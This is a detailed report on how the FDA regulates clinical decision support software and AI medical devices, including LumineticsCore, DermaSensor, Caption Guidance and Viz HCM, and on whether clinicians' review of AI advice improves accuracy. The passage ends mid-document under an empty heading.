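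The seriousness of the patient's condition mattered when a professional could not review the basis for a program's recommendation. In one example, a machine-learning program helped doctors tell seasonal influenza from illnesses such as the common cold but did not explain its logic or inputs. The FDA intended to oversee the program because it classed influenza as serious. It said the same program would no longer be a device if the maker explained the logic and inputs. For non-serious conditions, the agency was willing not to oversee an unexplained program, such as one that told doctors which class of over-the-counter allergy drug was likely to suit a patient.

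The FDA intended to oversee software for patients and caregivers if the condition was serious or critical, or if the user could not review the basis for a recommendation. A program that ranked over-the-counter cold remedies by the user's symptoms therefore fell under enforcement discretion if the user could review its basis. The agency thought it important that such a program warn about products with overlapping ingredients, since someone who takes two remedies containing acetaminophen (paracetamol) can overdose. Unlike software for patients, software that helped a doctor choose hay fever tablets fell under enforcement discretion even if the doctor could not review its basis.

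The FDA set a further condition for the one combination in which it was lenient with software for patients. The advice had to concern a type of decision that patients or caregivers routinely make without a professional, and the data and reasoning had to be of a kind they understand. Advice on choosing a sunscreen met this condition. Software that reminded a patient how to take a prescribed drug could also qualify, but not if it recommended a dose change that was neither overseen by a professional nor covered by the drug's labelling.

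This condition is a form of unaided competence, which the CDS Coalition had already included in its voluntary guidelines. The FDA applied it only to patients. The draft did not require a professional's software to concern decisions that that kind of professional routinely makes, so it treated a speech-language pathologist and an oncologist the same for decisions about a cancer drug. It did, however, recommend that makers describe the intended user, and its examples, "ultrasound technicians, vascular surgeons", were much narrower than "health care professional".

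*Clarifying clinical decision support* (2019), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, called the regulation of software for patients "more conservative" than that of software for professionals. Some of the difference came from the statute, under which only decision support software for professionals can fall outside the definition of a device. The rest was the FDA's choice, since the agency could decide which devices to enforce its requirements on.

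### The final guidance of 2022

The matrix was a proposal and never took effect. The FDA's final guidance of September 2022 dropped it and only referred readers to the IMDRF document for information on risk. The guidance also omitted the matrix's two kinds of enforcement discretion, for unexplained advice to professionals and for explained advice to patients about non-serious conditions. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the latest revision did not restore the discretion for consumer tools. Some low-risk software for patients may still benefit from other FDA policies, such as its policy on mobile medical applications.

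The 2022 guidance also narrowed criterion 3 for professionals. Software failed the criterion if it gave one specific answer instead of a list, calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease, or supported a time-critical decision. The FDA cited automation bias, arguing that a user who sees a single answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information.

Critics objected that Congress had not written these limits into the law, and some formally petitioned against the guidance. The FDA rejected the petition in January 2025. A year later, according to National Law Review, the agency loosened some of the positions it had defended.

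### The guidance of January 2026

The FDA issued the current guidance on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment, and corrected it on 29 January. The agency still holds that software fails criterion 3 if it gives a specific answer or directive, but now intends to exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. One example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

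Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a third law firm's reading, treats such software as non-device CDS. But under the text of the guidance, the software remains a device that the agency chooses not to regulate, and the agency could reverse that choice without action by Congress.

Covington observes that the FDA has not explained how a maker should establish that only one option is appropriate. A single recommendation may also be hard for users to check. A doctor shown only one antibiotic has to know the field well enough to think of the alternatives herself, whereas a ranked list of five would let her ask why the second is not first. The 2026 text no longer contains the earlier argument that single answers encourage automation bias, though human attention has not changed since the earlier version.

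The FDA still treats time-critical software as a device. In 2022 it did so mainly under criterion 3, reasoning that urgent advice directs the user. It now relies on criterion 4, because a professional facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The 6 January version still mentioned time under criterion 3, and the correction removed that reference. The new reasoning fits the statute better, since the statute requires that review be possible and review takes time.

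The result is the same for an expert user. One example is a program that takes a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a particular drug. A stroke specialist might be able to judge that advice in seconds, but the program is still a device when she uses it. Cooley calls the FDA's position controversial because physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice, and because the agency supports its concern about automation bias with only one citation, a 2004 conference paper on aerospace systems. That citation is weak support, but the concern has better evidence elsewhere, including the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues.

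The FDA has not defined "time-critical", but its examples suggest roughly what the term covers. The agency may exercise enforcement discretion for a program that estimates a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Advice on chronic back pain is acceptable, but advice on back pain after an injury is not if the patient may need immediate treatment. A mealtime insulin calculator for patients does not qualify, both because its user is not a professional and because the FDA considers the decision time-critical.

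### What the professional has to see

To meet criterion 4, the FDA recommends that makers provide four kinds of information, in the software or its labelling:

- The purpose of the software, the kind of professional who should use it and the patients it is for.
- The facts about the patient that the software needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be.
- A plain-language account of how the maker developed and tested the algorithm. This covers the general approach, the data and the results of any validation studies, so that the professional can judge whether the evidence applies to her patients.
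- Relevant facts about the individual patient, with a warning if any expected information is missing or looks wrong.

These are recommendations, so a maker may use another method if it lets the professional review the basis for the software's output. The FDA also warns against giving users too much detail. It wants makers to present the information that matters most to the decision first and make the rest available, and it says some makers will need to test whether users can use the information they see.

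The description of the algorithm should give the intended user enough detail to understand the basis of the recommendation, so whether a tool meets the test depends partly on the user's training. In five of its examples, the FDA writes that the intended professional is expected to have "sufficient time and training" to understand or assess the material behind the advice.

The amount of training a professional needs depends on the material they have to review. In the kidney failure example, the professional has to understand practice guidelines, and the software shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria for each treatment. In the chemotherapy example, the professional has to assess clinical studies. Checking whether a patient meets a written criterion takes less expertise than deciding whether a trial was sound, so a maker who wants to serve generalists could base the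 software on guidelines. The generalists would then depend on whoever wrote the guidelines to have judged the trials well.

### When the maker withholds the basis

In two of the FDA's examples, the user is suitably trained and has plenty of time, but the software still doesn't allow independent review. One program reads a woman's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. The maker trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and provides a summary of its performance. The labelling identifies the intended user and patients.

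The program does not adequately show which facts it took from the record or the radiologist's report, so a breast specialist cannot tell whether it used, for example, the fact that the patient's mother had breast cancer. It also does not show which variables most influenced the recommendation. If it recommends an extra ultrasound scan, the specialist can judge for herself whether the patient needs one, but she cannot find out why the program recommended it.

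The maker also leaves out details of the data, such as how the cases varied in breast density and ethnicity, and whether it tested the algorithm on different cases from those used to develop it. An algorithm usually looks more accurate on cases it has learned from. Without these details, the specialist cannot judge how well the summary of performance applies to her patients. The size of the dataset does not help her, because 100,000 cases may include few women like her patient.

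The depression example is closer to the chemotherapy ranking. The program uses the patient's diagnosis and demographics to search a database of clinical studies and rank the authorised treatments by reported outcomes. It shows the professional which facts it used, but does not supply the full study reports, identify the studies that most closely match the patient, or list the warnings and contraindications from the treatments' labelling. The chemotherapy program does all three, and the FDA counts it as non-device CDS if it also meets the other criteria.

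The two rankings work in almost the same way, and the FDA assumes an equally well-trained reader for each. A psychiatrist using the depression ranking could still reject a drug that her own knowledge told her was wrong for the patient. She is also trained to assess evidence, but the maker has given her too little to tell whether an unexpected drug ranked first because of a large, careful trial or a small, poor one, so she would have to trust the ranking or ignore it.

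### The chemotherapy ranking for four readers

The chemotherapy program meets criteria 1 and 2 for every reader because it uses only a recorded diagnosis, demographics and published studies. If it examined the biopsy slide, it would fail criterion 1 for every reader. Whether it meets criteria 3 and 4 depends on the reader.

An oncologist is the easiest case because she is a health care professional, receives a ranked list of options, and can reasonably be expected to have the training to assess cancer trials. She can also see from the disclosed inputs that the ranking did not account for the patient's poor kidney function.

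A primary care physician also satisfies criterion 3. He can read a trial report but may not know enough oncology to judge the ranking, so whether the program meets criterion 4 for him depends on what it means to assess the studies. A maker who named primary care physicians as intended users could argue that they have sufficient training, and the FDA has published nothing that clearly rules this out. If the maker names only oncologists, a primary care physician can still open the program, but this would not change its legal status because the test concerns the intended user.

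The nurse who gives chemotherapy every day is also a health care professional under the FDA's definition, so a maker could name oncology nurses as the intended users and meet the part of criterion 3 that concerns the user. Criterion 4 would be harder to meet, because she would have to compare trials. The statute's wording is arguably another obstacle, because it refers to a professional who uses the advice "to make a clinical diagnosis or treatment decision". It is odd to describe the nurse as the person whose judgement prevails over the software's when she does not ordinarily choose the drug. Both objections are stronger for a nurse from a general ward.

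A version intended for patients fails criterion 3, however well it explains its recommendations. It is a device even if the patient is a retired biostatistician with cancer who might assess the trials better than most doctors. The 2019 matrix would not have helped her either, because cancer is at least a serious condition and people do not routinely choose chemotherapy without a doctor. These rules do not prevent an oncologist from showing her the ranking and going through it with her.

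### Is naming the user enough?

The FDA's definition of a health care professional also covers dentists, clinical social workers, occupational therapists and technologists, and it does not rank them. The software provisions of the statute use the term without defining it. Criterion 3 therefore separates people with a licence, registration or certificate from people without one. Any finer match between the tool and the user's training has to come from criterion 4 and the intended user the maker names.

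On one reading, this is sufficient. The phrase "such health care professional" ties the review to the person who receives the advice, and the FDA says the basis should be understandable to the intended user. A maker who names licensed practical nurses as the intended users would have to give them a basis they can judge. This is easy for a drug-allergy warning but may be impossible for the chemotherapy ranking. A fixed ranking of professions would handle such cases worse, because competence varies with the decision. If a maker badly mismatches the software and its intended users, the FDA can dispute that the software meets criterion 4, or the Secretary can use the power to bring dangerous software back under regulation.

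The maker names the intended user and also makes the first judgement about whether the software is a device. A maker who decides that it is not a device does not have to file an application, so the FDA may never examine the claim. In its examples, the FDA assumes that the intended professional has "sufficient time and training", but it does not say how a maker should verify this. The guidance is also non-binding. The Secretary's power is slow to use and requires a finding about serious harm, which is difficult to make before patients have been harmed.

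Suppose a company sells the chemotherapy program with the label "for medical oncologists", and a competitor sells an identical program "for health care professionals", a group that includes dentists and speech-language pathologists. The FDA could object that most of this group cannot assess cancer trials, but it has not said whether the basis for a recommendation must be clear to every kind of professional on the label, to the typical one or only to the best qualified. Advice to investors and product leaders in National Law Review describes the test as whether the reasoning is "clear enough for a clinician to evaluate". A company that follows this advice could easily check only that an oncologist can evaluate the reasoning, then sell the program to all health care professionals.

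The first reading is probably the better account of the law. The statute connects the basis to a particular recipient, and it would make little sense to require a reviewable basis but ignore whether the recipient can review it. But the arrangement is weak protection for patients. It relies on the maker to name a narrow group honestly and sell to that group, and on hospitals to give the software to the people on the label. Section 520(o)(1)(E) does not require anyone to check that they do.

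### Can a language model supply a reviewable basis?

The chemotherapy program follows a method that its maker can describe. A language model calculates its answer from an enormous number of learned values, and nobody can explain those calculations to a doctor in plain language. The model can still write a paragraph of reasons with citations, which raises the question of whether these count as a basis under criterion 4.

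The 2026 guidance gives no direct answer. It mentions AI only in passing, and Covington notes that it does not address medical chatbots for clinicians. In 2022 the FDA recommended a summary of the software's "logic or methods", but it now recommends one of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) concludes that developers may have more ways to satisfy the criterion. A chatbot maker might therefore be able to say that its tool searches the medical literature and uses a language model to summarise what it finds.

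Whether a doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation depends largely on what "basis" means. It could mean whatever would justify the recommendation, in which case she has reviewed it once she has read a sound guideline that supports the answer, however the model arrived at it. It could also mean whatever produced the recommendation. The FDA's examples lean towards this stricter meaning, since they refer to studies "being relied upon" and to the variables that "influenced" the advice. A model's written reasons may fail this test because the model generates them as more text, and they can form a good argument without accurately describing what led to the answer.

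Citations support independent review better than a model's stated reasons do, because the reader can check them against a source outside the model. If a tool gives the usual dose of a drug as 5 mg and links to the approved labelling, a pharmacist can open the labelling and find the number. For her purposes, the labelling is the basis for the tool's answer. Such a tool resembles the FDA's examples of software that matches a patient's details to guidelines or peer-reviewed literature.

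Citations are less useful when the tool weighs several sources to advise on a particular patient. The doctor can check whether each paper supports the sentence attached to it, but she cannot see which papers the model left out. An answer citing three favourable trials may look well supported if she does not know about a fourth that found harm. The chemotherapy program avoids much of this problem by disclosing how it selected the studies. If a citation leads to an abstract and the full paper is behind a paywall, the tool has the same defect as the depression ranking, whose users could not read the full reports.

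The user's training makes a large difference when a tool cites research that does not apply, as OpenEvidence did in an answer about miscarriage. Fluent reasons can widen the gap between experts and novices, because a novice can judge only whether the reasons sound sensible, while an expert can test them against what she knows.

A general chat tool also makes the law's categories hard to apply. The statute treats each function of a product separately, so the FDA may regulate one part of a program and not another. That works when a product has a separate drug-interaction checker and image reader. In a chat window, a doctor can ask for a guideline on high blood pressure and a minute later ask what to do for a patient who is having a stroke. The maker can state that it does not intend the tool for urgent decisions, but doctors can still ask about them in the same window.

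The most defensible position is that a citation can count as a reviewable basis when the recommendation closely follows a source that the intended user can open and understand. Stated reasons alone probably do not count. Advice that combines many sources for one patient would need at least a description of how the tool searches and what it leaves out. The FDA has not adopted this or any other position.

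In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text or images. The paper suggests grading risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. According to the FDA's announcement, it also discusses testing the software's competence in a way loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify. The FDA's web page states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy.

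Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes competing advice to the agency, which had received more than 500 comments by then. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way". Clinicians who consult language models today are therefore using tools whose answers and citations the FDA has not reviewed.

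## Tools authorised for a named kind of user

Software that fails any of the four criteria can still reach clinicians as a medical device. Its user may be unable to check an individual result because the software analyses a pattern that she cannot see or has never learned to read. The FDA reviews the evidence for a new type of diagnostic tool before it goes on sale, and part of that evidence usually comes from the kind of person who will use it. The agency asks whether patients get accurate results when someone with a family doctor's training, or less, runs a retinal test, and does not require the doctor to be able to read a retina herself.

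### From intended use to special controls

US law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of class I devices, such as elastic bandages, mostly follow general rules on manufacturing and labelling. Class II devices must also meet special controls, requirements that the FDA writes for a specific type of device. Class III devices need the most demanding form of approval. A new type of device falls into class III automatically, but if its risk is low to moderate, the maker can ask for a lower class through the De Novo process, the subject of the FDA's *De Novo Classification Process (Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation)* (2021).

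The maker first writes an intended-use statement, which describes what the tool does, which patients it is for and often who will use it. This determines who should take part in the studies. A maker who wants to sell a skin-cancer device to family doctors learns little from testing it with dermatologists, who would catch many of the cancers anyway.

Some studies measure only the software's accuracy, while others compare users' decisions with and without it. For one new type of device, the FDA required evidence that users did better with it than unaided, according to *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, a review by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers. Makers also run usability tests, in which a small group of people use the product and answer questions about its instructions. A nurse could pass such a test by placing a probe correctly and knowing what each result means, but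 still make worse referral decisions with the device than without it.

Buyers can then learn from the labelling how the tool performed, who should use it and when not to use it. If operating the tool takes skill, the special controls may also require a training programme and proof that the programme works. As Innolitics notes, later makers of similar products must meet the same controls. The first product therefore largely determines what those makers must show about their users.

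### Diabetic eye screening in primary care

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can threaten sight before the patient notices anything. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect more than mild cases in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. The agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, describes the users only as "health care providers".

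A staff member photographs each eye twice with a particular camera, decides which pictures to send to a server and whether to retake any. If the pictures are good enough, the software returns an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to rescreen in 12 months, as quoted in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. No clinician has to interpret the pictures, but a physician reviews the result and advises the patient about referral.

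The main study supporting authorisation enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The operators had to attest beforehand that they had never taken images of the eye. They received four hours of training and none after that. During the same visit, a professional photographer took a fuller set of images with a different camera, and three expert readers graded those without seeing the software's results.

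The researchers could compare the two for 819 people. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others (its specificity). Both results exceeded the thresholds the study had set, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, although the confidence interval for sensitivity (81.9% to 92.9%) extends below 85%.

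These figures describe the software and the novice operators together, since a blurred or badly centred picture would have worsened the results. They exclude 33 people for whom the software gave no usable result. Under the label, the practice must retest such patients at once or refer them to an eye care provider, because whatever spoiled the picture, such as a cataract, may itself need treatment.

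Patients with a positive result go on to an eye care provider, who can catch a false alarm, but nobody with comparable training examines patients with a negative result. The 25 people the software missed would have had to wait for their next screening. IMDRF's prediabetes program has the same gap, because the clinician sees only the flagged cases. The label asks physicians to strongly encourage patients with negative results to return.

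The special controls require the maker to provide training in taking good pictures, test how the training affects users' performance, and measure how much results vary between users and cameras. The labelling must warn that the device gives "a screening diagnosis only" and that follow-up care is critical. When AEYE Health sought clearance for a similar system in 2022, it too tested usability with novice operators, according to Innolitics.

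### A skin-lesion device for physicians who are not dermatologists

The FDA authorised DermaSensor in January 2024 for a much narrower group of users, "physicians who are not dermatologists", to help them decide whether to refer a patient aged 40 or over to a dermatologist. The physician must already find the lesion suspicious, so she cannot use the device to screen a patient's whole skin. She touches a probe to the lesion, and the device shines light into it and analyses the light that scatters back. It displays either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", and the second result comes with a score from 1 to 10 for similarity to cancer. She cannot check the light spectrum herself, but she can look at the lesion and knows the patient's history, and the label instructs her to use both.

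The FDA's decision summary, also on Innolitics, describes a pivotal study at 22 sites in the US and Australia. Thirty primary care physicians enrolled 1,005 patients with 1,579 suspicious lesions, scanned each lesion without seeing the result, and biopsied it. Laboratory specialists found 224 cancers or highly abnormal moles. The device flagged 95.5% of these, while the physicians identified 83.0% using their own judgement. Its specificity was only 20.7%, compared with 54.2% for the physicians, so it returned "Investigate Further" for 1,074 of the 1,355 low-risk lesions. It was least sensitive to melanoma, the most dangerous of the three cancers, catching 24 of 29.

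The device comes close to flagging nearly everything, which is one way to reach high sensitivity. It still does better than the physicians would have done by lowering their threshold for referral. According to the FDA summary, the physicians' specificity would have fallen to an estimated 9.0% at the device's level of sensitivity.

That study did not show what physicians do once they see the result. Three further studies tested this by showing primary care physicians images of lesions, with and without the device's output, and asking whether they would refer the patient.

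| Lesions | Physicians | Sensitivity, without and with device | Specificity, without and with device |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cancers and benign lesions | 108 | 82.0%, 91.4% | 44.2%, 32.4% |
| Mostly pigmented lesions | 77 | 80.5%, 86.3% | 45.7%, 35.1% |
| Mostly lesions suggestive of melanoma | 118 | 73.7%, 81.8% | 44.2%, 38.6% |

In each study, physicians caught more cancers with the device but also referred more harmless lesions. The number of extra unnecessary referrals for each extra cancer caught depends on how common cancer is among the lesions. Suppose physicians assess 1,000 suspicious lesions, 142 of them malignant, as in the pivotal study, and perform as they did in the first row of the table. With the device, they would refer about 13 more cancers and about 101 more harmless lesions, a ratio of roughly eight to one. If only 50 of the 1,000 lesions were malignant, the ratio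 would be about 24 to one.

The physicians' specificity with the device was still higher than the device's own in the pivotal study. The FDA took this as a sign that physicians' judgement removes some of the device's false alarms, though the two figures come from different sets of lesions. In the study of pigmented lesions, physicians who saw the device's output changed 248 wrong decisions not to refer into referrals, but they also reversed 49 correct referrals and so missed cancers. The FDA concluded that the device was five times as likely to correct a decision as to harm one. That ratio does not count the harmless lesions that physicians referred only because of the device.

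The score should help the physician weigh a positive result, since 61% of lesions scoring 10 in the pivotal study were malignant, compared with 6% of those scoring 1. However, the score often changes when the same lesion is rescanned. Scores from 1 to 8 repeated less than 37.5% of the time. Even the "Monitor" result repeated only 46% of the time, so a physician reassured by one scan might get the opposite answer from the next. The FDA accepted this in light of the clinical studies, and the labelling reports it.

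After a positive result, the usual next step is referral to a dermatologist, who decides whether to take a biopsy. After a "Monitor" result, the decision stays with the same physician, who can still refer the patient. According to the label, the physician's clinical concern should be the main basis for referring people with darker skin who have suspicious pigmented lesions, because the studies included few melanomas in such patients. The physician's judgement is therefore most important where evidence for the device is weakest, although a non-dermatologist may also have seen few of these melanomas.

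In March 2026 the FDA moved two types of melanoma-detection device from class III to class II (FDA, 2026). The new classification covers devices for "physicians trained in the diagnosis and management of skin cancer" (FDA, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices*). DermaSensor, a similar device, has a separate classification for physicians without that training.

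False alarms are a good reason to authorise tools separately for family doctors and dermatologists. Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care* reports that the makers of an earlier device discontinued it because its specificity of 10% led to unnecessary biopsies. When a family doctor acts on a false alarm, the patient first sees a dermatologist, who may decide that no biopsy is needed, but there is usually no further expert to stop the biopsy if a dermatologist acts on one.

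### Heart ultrasound by nurses

An ultrasound examination of the heart requires skill both in holding the probe at the right place and angle to get a clear view and in interpreting the moving images. Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, helps only with getting the view. According to the decision summary in Innolitics' *Caption Guidance*, the software shows the user how to move the probe, rates the image as it changes, and automatically records a clip when the quality is good enough.

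The intended-use statement refers to "medical professionals", which covers both trained sonographers and people with no specialised ultrasound training. The maker tested the two groups separately. In the pivotal study, eight registered nurses without such training each scanned 30 patients and tried to obtain ten standard views. A sonographer scanned the same patients without the software. Five cardiologists, who did not know the other results, judged whether each examination was good enough to assess particular features of the heart.

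The nurses' scans were good enough to judge the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in 98.8% of patients. They were good enough to check for fluid around the heart in the same share of patients, and to judge the size of the right ventricle in 92.5%. On these four questions, the cardiologists reached the same finding from the nurse's scan as from the sonographer's in 92.5% to 99.6% of cases.

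Results were worse for some secondary measures. Only 57.5% of the nurses' scans (confidence interval 41.5% to 73.5%) were adequate for judging the size of the inferior vena cava, the large vein that returns blood from the lower body, so the study offers little support for having nurses scan for that purpose. The sample of eight nurses was also small. The researchers trained a replacement for any nurse who left before finishing her 30 scans, so the results describe people who completed the work and might overstate what an average ward nurse would achieve.

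The nurse decides how to move the probe and whether to keep trying for a better image, but not what the scan shows. The special controls require a warning that only qualified medical professionals may interpret the images, and under the label, whoever interprets the images is responsible for checking that they are adequate. If they are not, the patient needs another scan. This is a stronger safeguard than the one in retinal screening, because an expert looks at every examination, including the normal ones, and a cardiologist can usually see that an image is poor.

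The controls also require makers to test such products with representative users, describe the intended users and the training they should have, and show that the training works. But a result from one version of the software may not hold for the next. Caption Health, the maker, has a plan that lets it make certain changes without a new application. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared an expanded plan for the product, by then called Cardiac Guidance, which adds a protocol for validating modified versions with the intended user groups, including non-experts, and usability tests for interface changes.

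### Software that flags possible heart conditions

In September 2026 the FDA published an order classifying "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software", which suggests that a patient may have a heart or circulatory condition and needs further tests. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), the device centre's news page, lists the notice under 10 September. Blankenship (2026) reports in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* that the order took effect the next day but that the classification has applied since August 2023. The order puts the software in class II and resulted from the FDA's decision on one product, Viz HCM.

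Viz HCM analyses routine electrocardiograms (ECGs) for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* reports a test on 3,196 past recordings from three Massachusetts hospitals. Sensitivity was 68.4% and specificity 99.1%. Because the disease is rare, only 13.7% of those flagged would have it, assuming it affects two in every 1,000 people. The software would also miss almost a third of people with the disease. A user therefore needs to understand that a flag is only a reason to investigate further, and that the absence of a flag does not rule out the disease.

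The special controls in that decision address this mainly through labelling and usability testing. Makers must assess whether intended users might misinterpret the output in the setting where they will work. The label must warn against ruling out follow-up because the software raised no flag, state that the output does not replace a full evaluation, and explain which tests typically come next. The controls do not specify a profession or specialty and, unlike those for retinal screening and ultrasound guidance, do not require a training programme. They do require clinical performance testing, but for Viz HCM that meant running the software on stored recordings, with no clinician making decisions.

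The FDA listed over-reliance on the output as a risk, with usability testing and labelling as the remedies. In Viz HCM's usability test, all 16 participants understood what the flag meant and that they should not diagnose from it, and 15 acknowledged it and reviewed the ECG. The test shows that people can understand the instructions when observed, but it is weak evidence of how users would behave in a busy clinic where most flags are false.

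Fox reports in *Viz.ai gets FDA De Novo approval for AI-enabled heart disease detection* that the Viz HCM app alerts cardiology specialists, who assess the patient further. But the app's device class allows much wider use. RegDataLab's *SFR — Hypertension Machine Learning-Based Notification Software Class II* lists Apple's hypertension notification feature, which alerts the person wearing the watch, under the same regulation.

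The FDA also used the regulation in August 2026 to clear Tempus ECG-PH, software that looks for signs of high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, as the agency's letter on Innolitics shows. Hodson (2026), in *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs*, reports that users should always interpret the software's result alongside the original ECG, the patient's symptoms and other tests. A cardiologist can do all of that, but a watch wearer who gets an alert can do little except see a doctor. The shared regulation is defensible because every user has the same basic task of arranging further tests.

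### Generative AI devices

All of these tools have only a few possible outputs, so a maker can test how users respond to each one, which is impossible with a language model. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considers how to regulate generative AI devices. Reuter (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* that the agency is weighing the technology's "unique risks" against its potential for patient care.

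The paper proposes a scale that runs from tools that give information to tools that act alone. This scale largely measures human oversight, since a person still makes the decision when a tool only gives information but may not see it when the tool acts alone. The paper also proposes grading the consequences of relying on a wrong output. These depend on the user, because a pharmacist would probably question an invented drug dose that a patient might accept.

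The paper discusses testing software for competence the way physicians are tested. This would suit open-ended software better than a trial of every question, because medical examiners also sample a candidate's knowledge and infer the rest. But a physician acts on her own knowledge after passing, whereas a model's user may leave out a symptom when asking or misread the answer. A model's examination score therefore could not replace studies like DermaSensor's, which measured the physician's decision after she saw the output.

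### From accuracy to patients' health

An accurate result helps a patient only if someone acts on it and the action works. LumineticsCore's study shows that novices can produce a reliable screening result, but it did not track whether patients then visited an eye specialist or kept their sight. DermaSensor's studies did not measure whether patients had cancers removed earlier, or whether the extra referrals made other people wait longer for a dermatologist. The physicians in DermaSensor's three decision studies also worked from pictures and could not question or examine the patients.

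Such evidence is rare for AI devices in general. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that only 34 of 1,357 authorised devices had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Researchers had evaluated just three using outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Not every device needs a mortality trial. For ultrasound guidance, it may be enough to know that cardiologists reach the same findings from a nurse's scan. But a screening tool is meant to improve patients' health, and its accuracy alone cannot show that it does.

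The FDA might also see less evidence before products go on sale. In December 2025, it asked for comments on a petition to exempt several kinds of imaging software, including programs that help detect cancer, from part of its premarket review (FDA, 2025). According to PolicyRisk's *FDA Mulls Skipping Approvals for Radiology AI Aids*, the exemption would apply to makers that already have a clearance, if they monitor their products after sale and provide transparency and training. The special controls would stay in force, so makers would still need the same evidence about users, but the FDA would not check it before each new product reached users.

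### Use outside the named group

The protection also depends on the right person using the tool. LumineticsCore, DermaSensor and Caption Guidance are prescription devices, so they can be sold only to licensed practitioners or people acting on their orders. This restriction does not control who uses them inside a clinic. The FDA regulates what makers sell and claim, and generally leaves practitioners free to use a lawfully sold device as they judge best.

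DermaSensor's label names only physicians as users, and only physicians took part in the studies of referral decisions. Its usability test included 15 physicians and 15 other clinicians (physician assistants, nurse practitioners and registered nurses). All 30 could identify the approved uses and the situations in which not to use the device, so a clinic manager might reasonably conclude that a nurse can run it. A nurse who scans a lesion for a physician to assess stays close to what the maker tested. But if she decides alone whether the patient needs a dermatologist, nobody knows whether she would correct as many of the device's false alarms as a physician would, or abandon more correct referrals.

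Marketing can also widen the group. In a June 2026 compendium for clinicians, DermaSensor (2026) describes a device that "equips all physicians" to test skin lesions, although the label excludes dermatologists. A dermatologist would be better qualified than the named user, but the studies do not show whether the device would help her. She already catches more cancers than a family doctor, so she has less to gain from the device's sensitivity, and its many false alarms could lead her to take biopsies she would otherwise avoid.

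## Whether training helps users catch wrong advice

A rule that lets only physicians act on a tool's output is based on the assumption that physicians will correct the tool when it is wrong. Training may help them do that, but it may also make them more likely to reject correct advice. Researchers have measured both tendencies by giving clinicians with different training a mix of correct and incorrect advice and recording their responses.

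### When review beats the software alone

Suppose that software is right in a share p of cases. Its user corrects a share c of its errors, meaning that she rejects the wrong answer and gives the right one. She also overrides a share d of its correct answers. The share of cases she gets right is then:

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c

Suppose the software is right in a share p of cases, and a user overrides a right answer with probability d and corrects a wrong one with probability c. She is then right in a share p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c of cases. This is better than accepting every answer only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, which means (1 − p)c > pd, or c/d > p/(1 − p). When the software is right 90% of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to override a right one. When it is right 98% of the time, she must be more than 49 times as likely.

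This table uses invented figures for two users:

| | c | d | Accuracy if p = 0.90 | Accuracy if p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.902 | 0.964 |
| Specialist | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.915 | 0.943 |
| Software alone | | | 0.900 | 0.980 |

Both users improve on the weaker software's results and worsen the better software's, and the specialist has the larger effect in each case. Out of 1,000 cases, the better software gets 20 wrong. The specialist corrects 12 of these but overrides 49 correct answers, while the generalist corrects 4 and overrides about 20. The two users do equally well when the software is right about 93% of the time.

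The model weights all mistakes equally. If the 12 errors would have killed patients and the 49 overrides only replaced one adequate antibiotic with another, the specialist's review would be well worth having. The model also compares the user only with the software, so it leaves out how much better she does with the software than alone.

Another omission is how far people and software make the same mistakes. A dermatologist who diagnoses 90% of skin lesions correctly may do much worse on the lesions the software gets wrong, because many of them will be unusual or hard to see. Her c would then be well below 0.9 even if she never looked at the software's answer. Automation bias lowers c further, by the difference between how often she would be right on those cases working alone and how often she is right after seeing the wrong answer. Both c and d can also change over time. Someone who meets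 one error a month may stop looking for errors, so better software could lower c.

### Specialists and non-specialists

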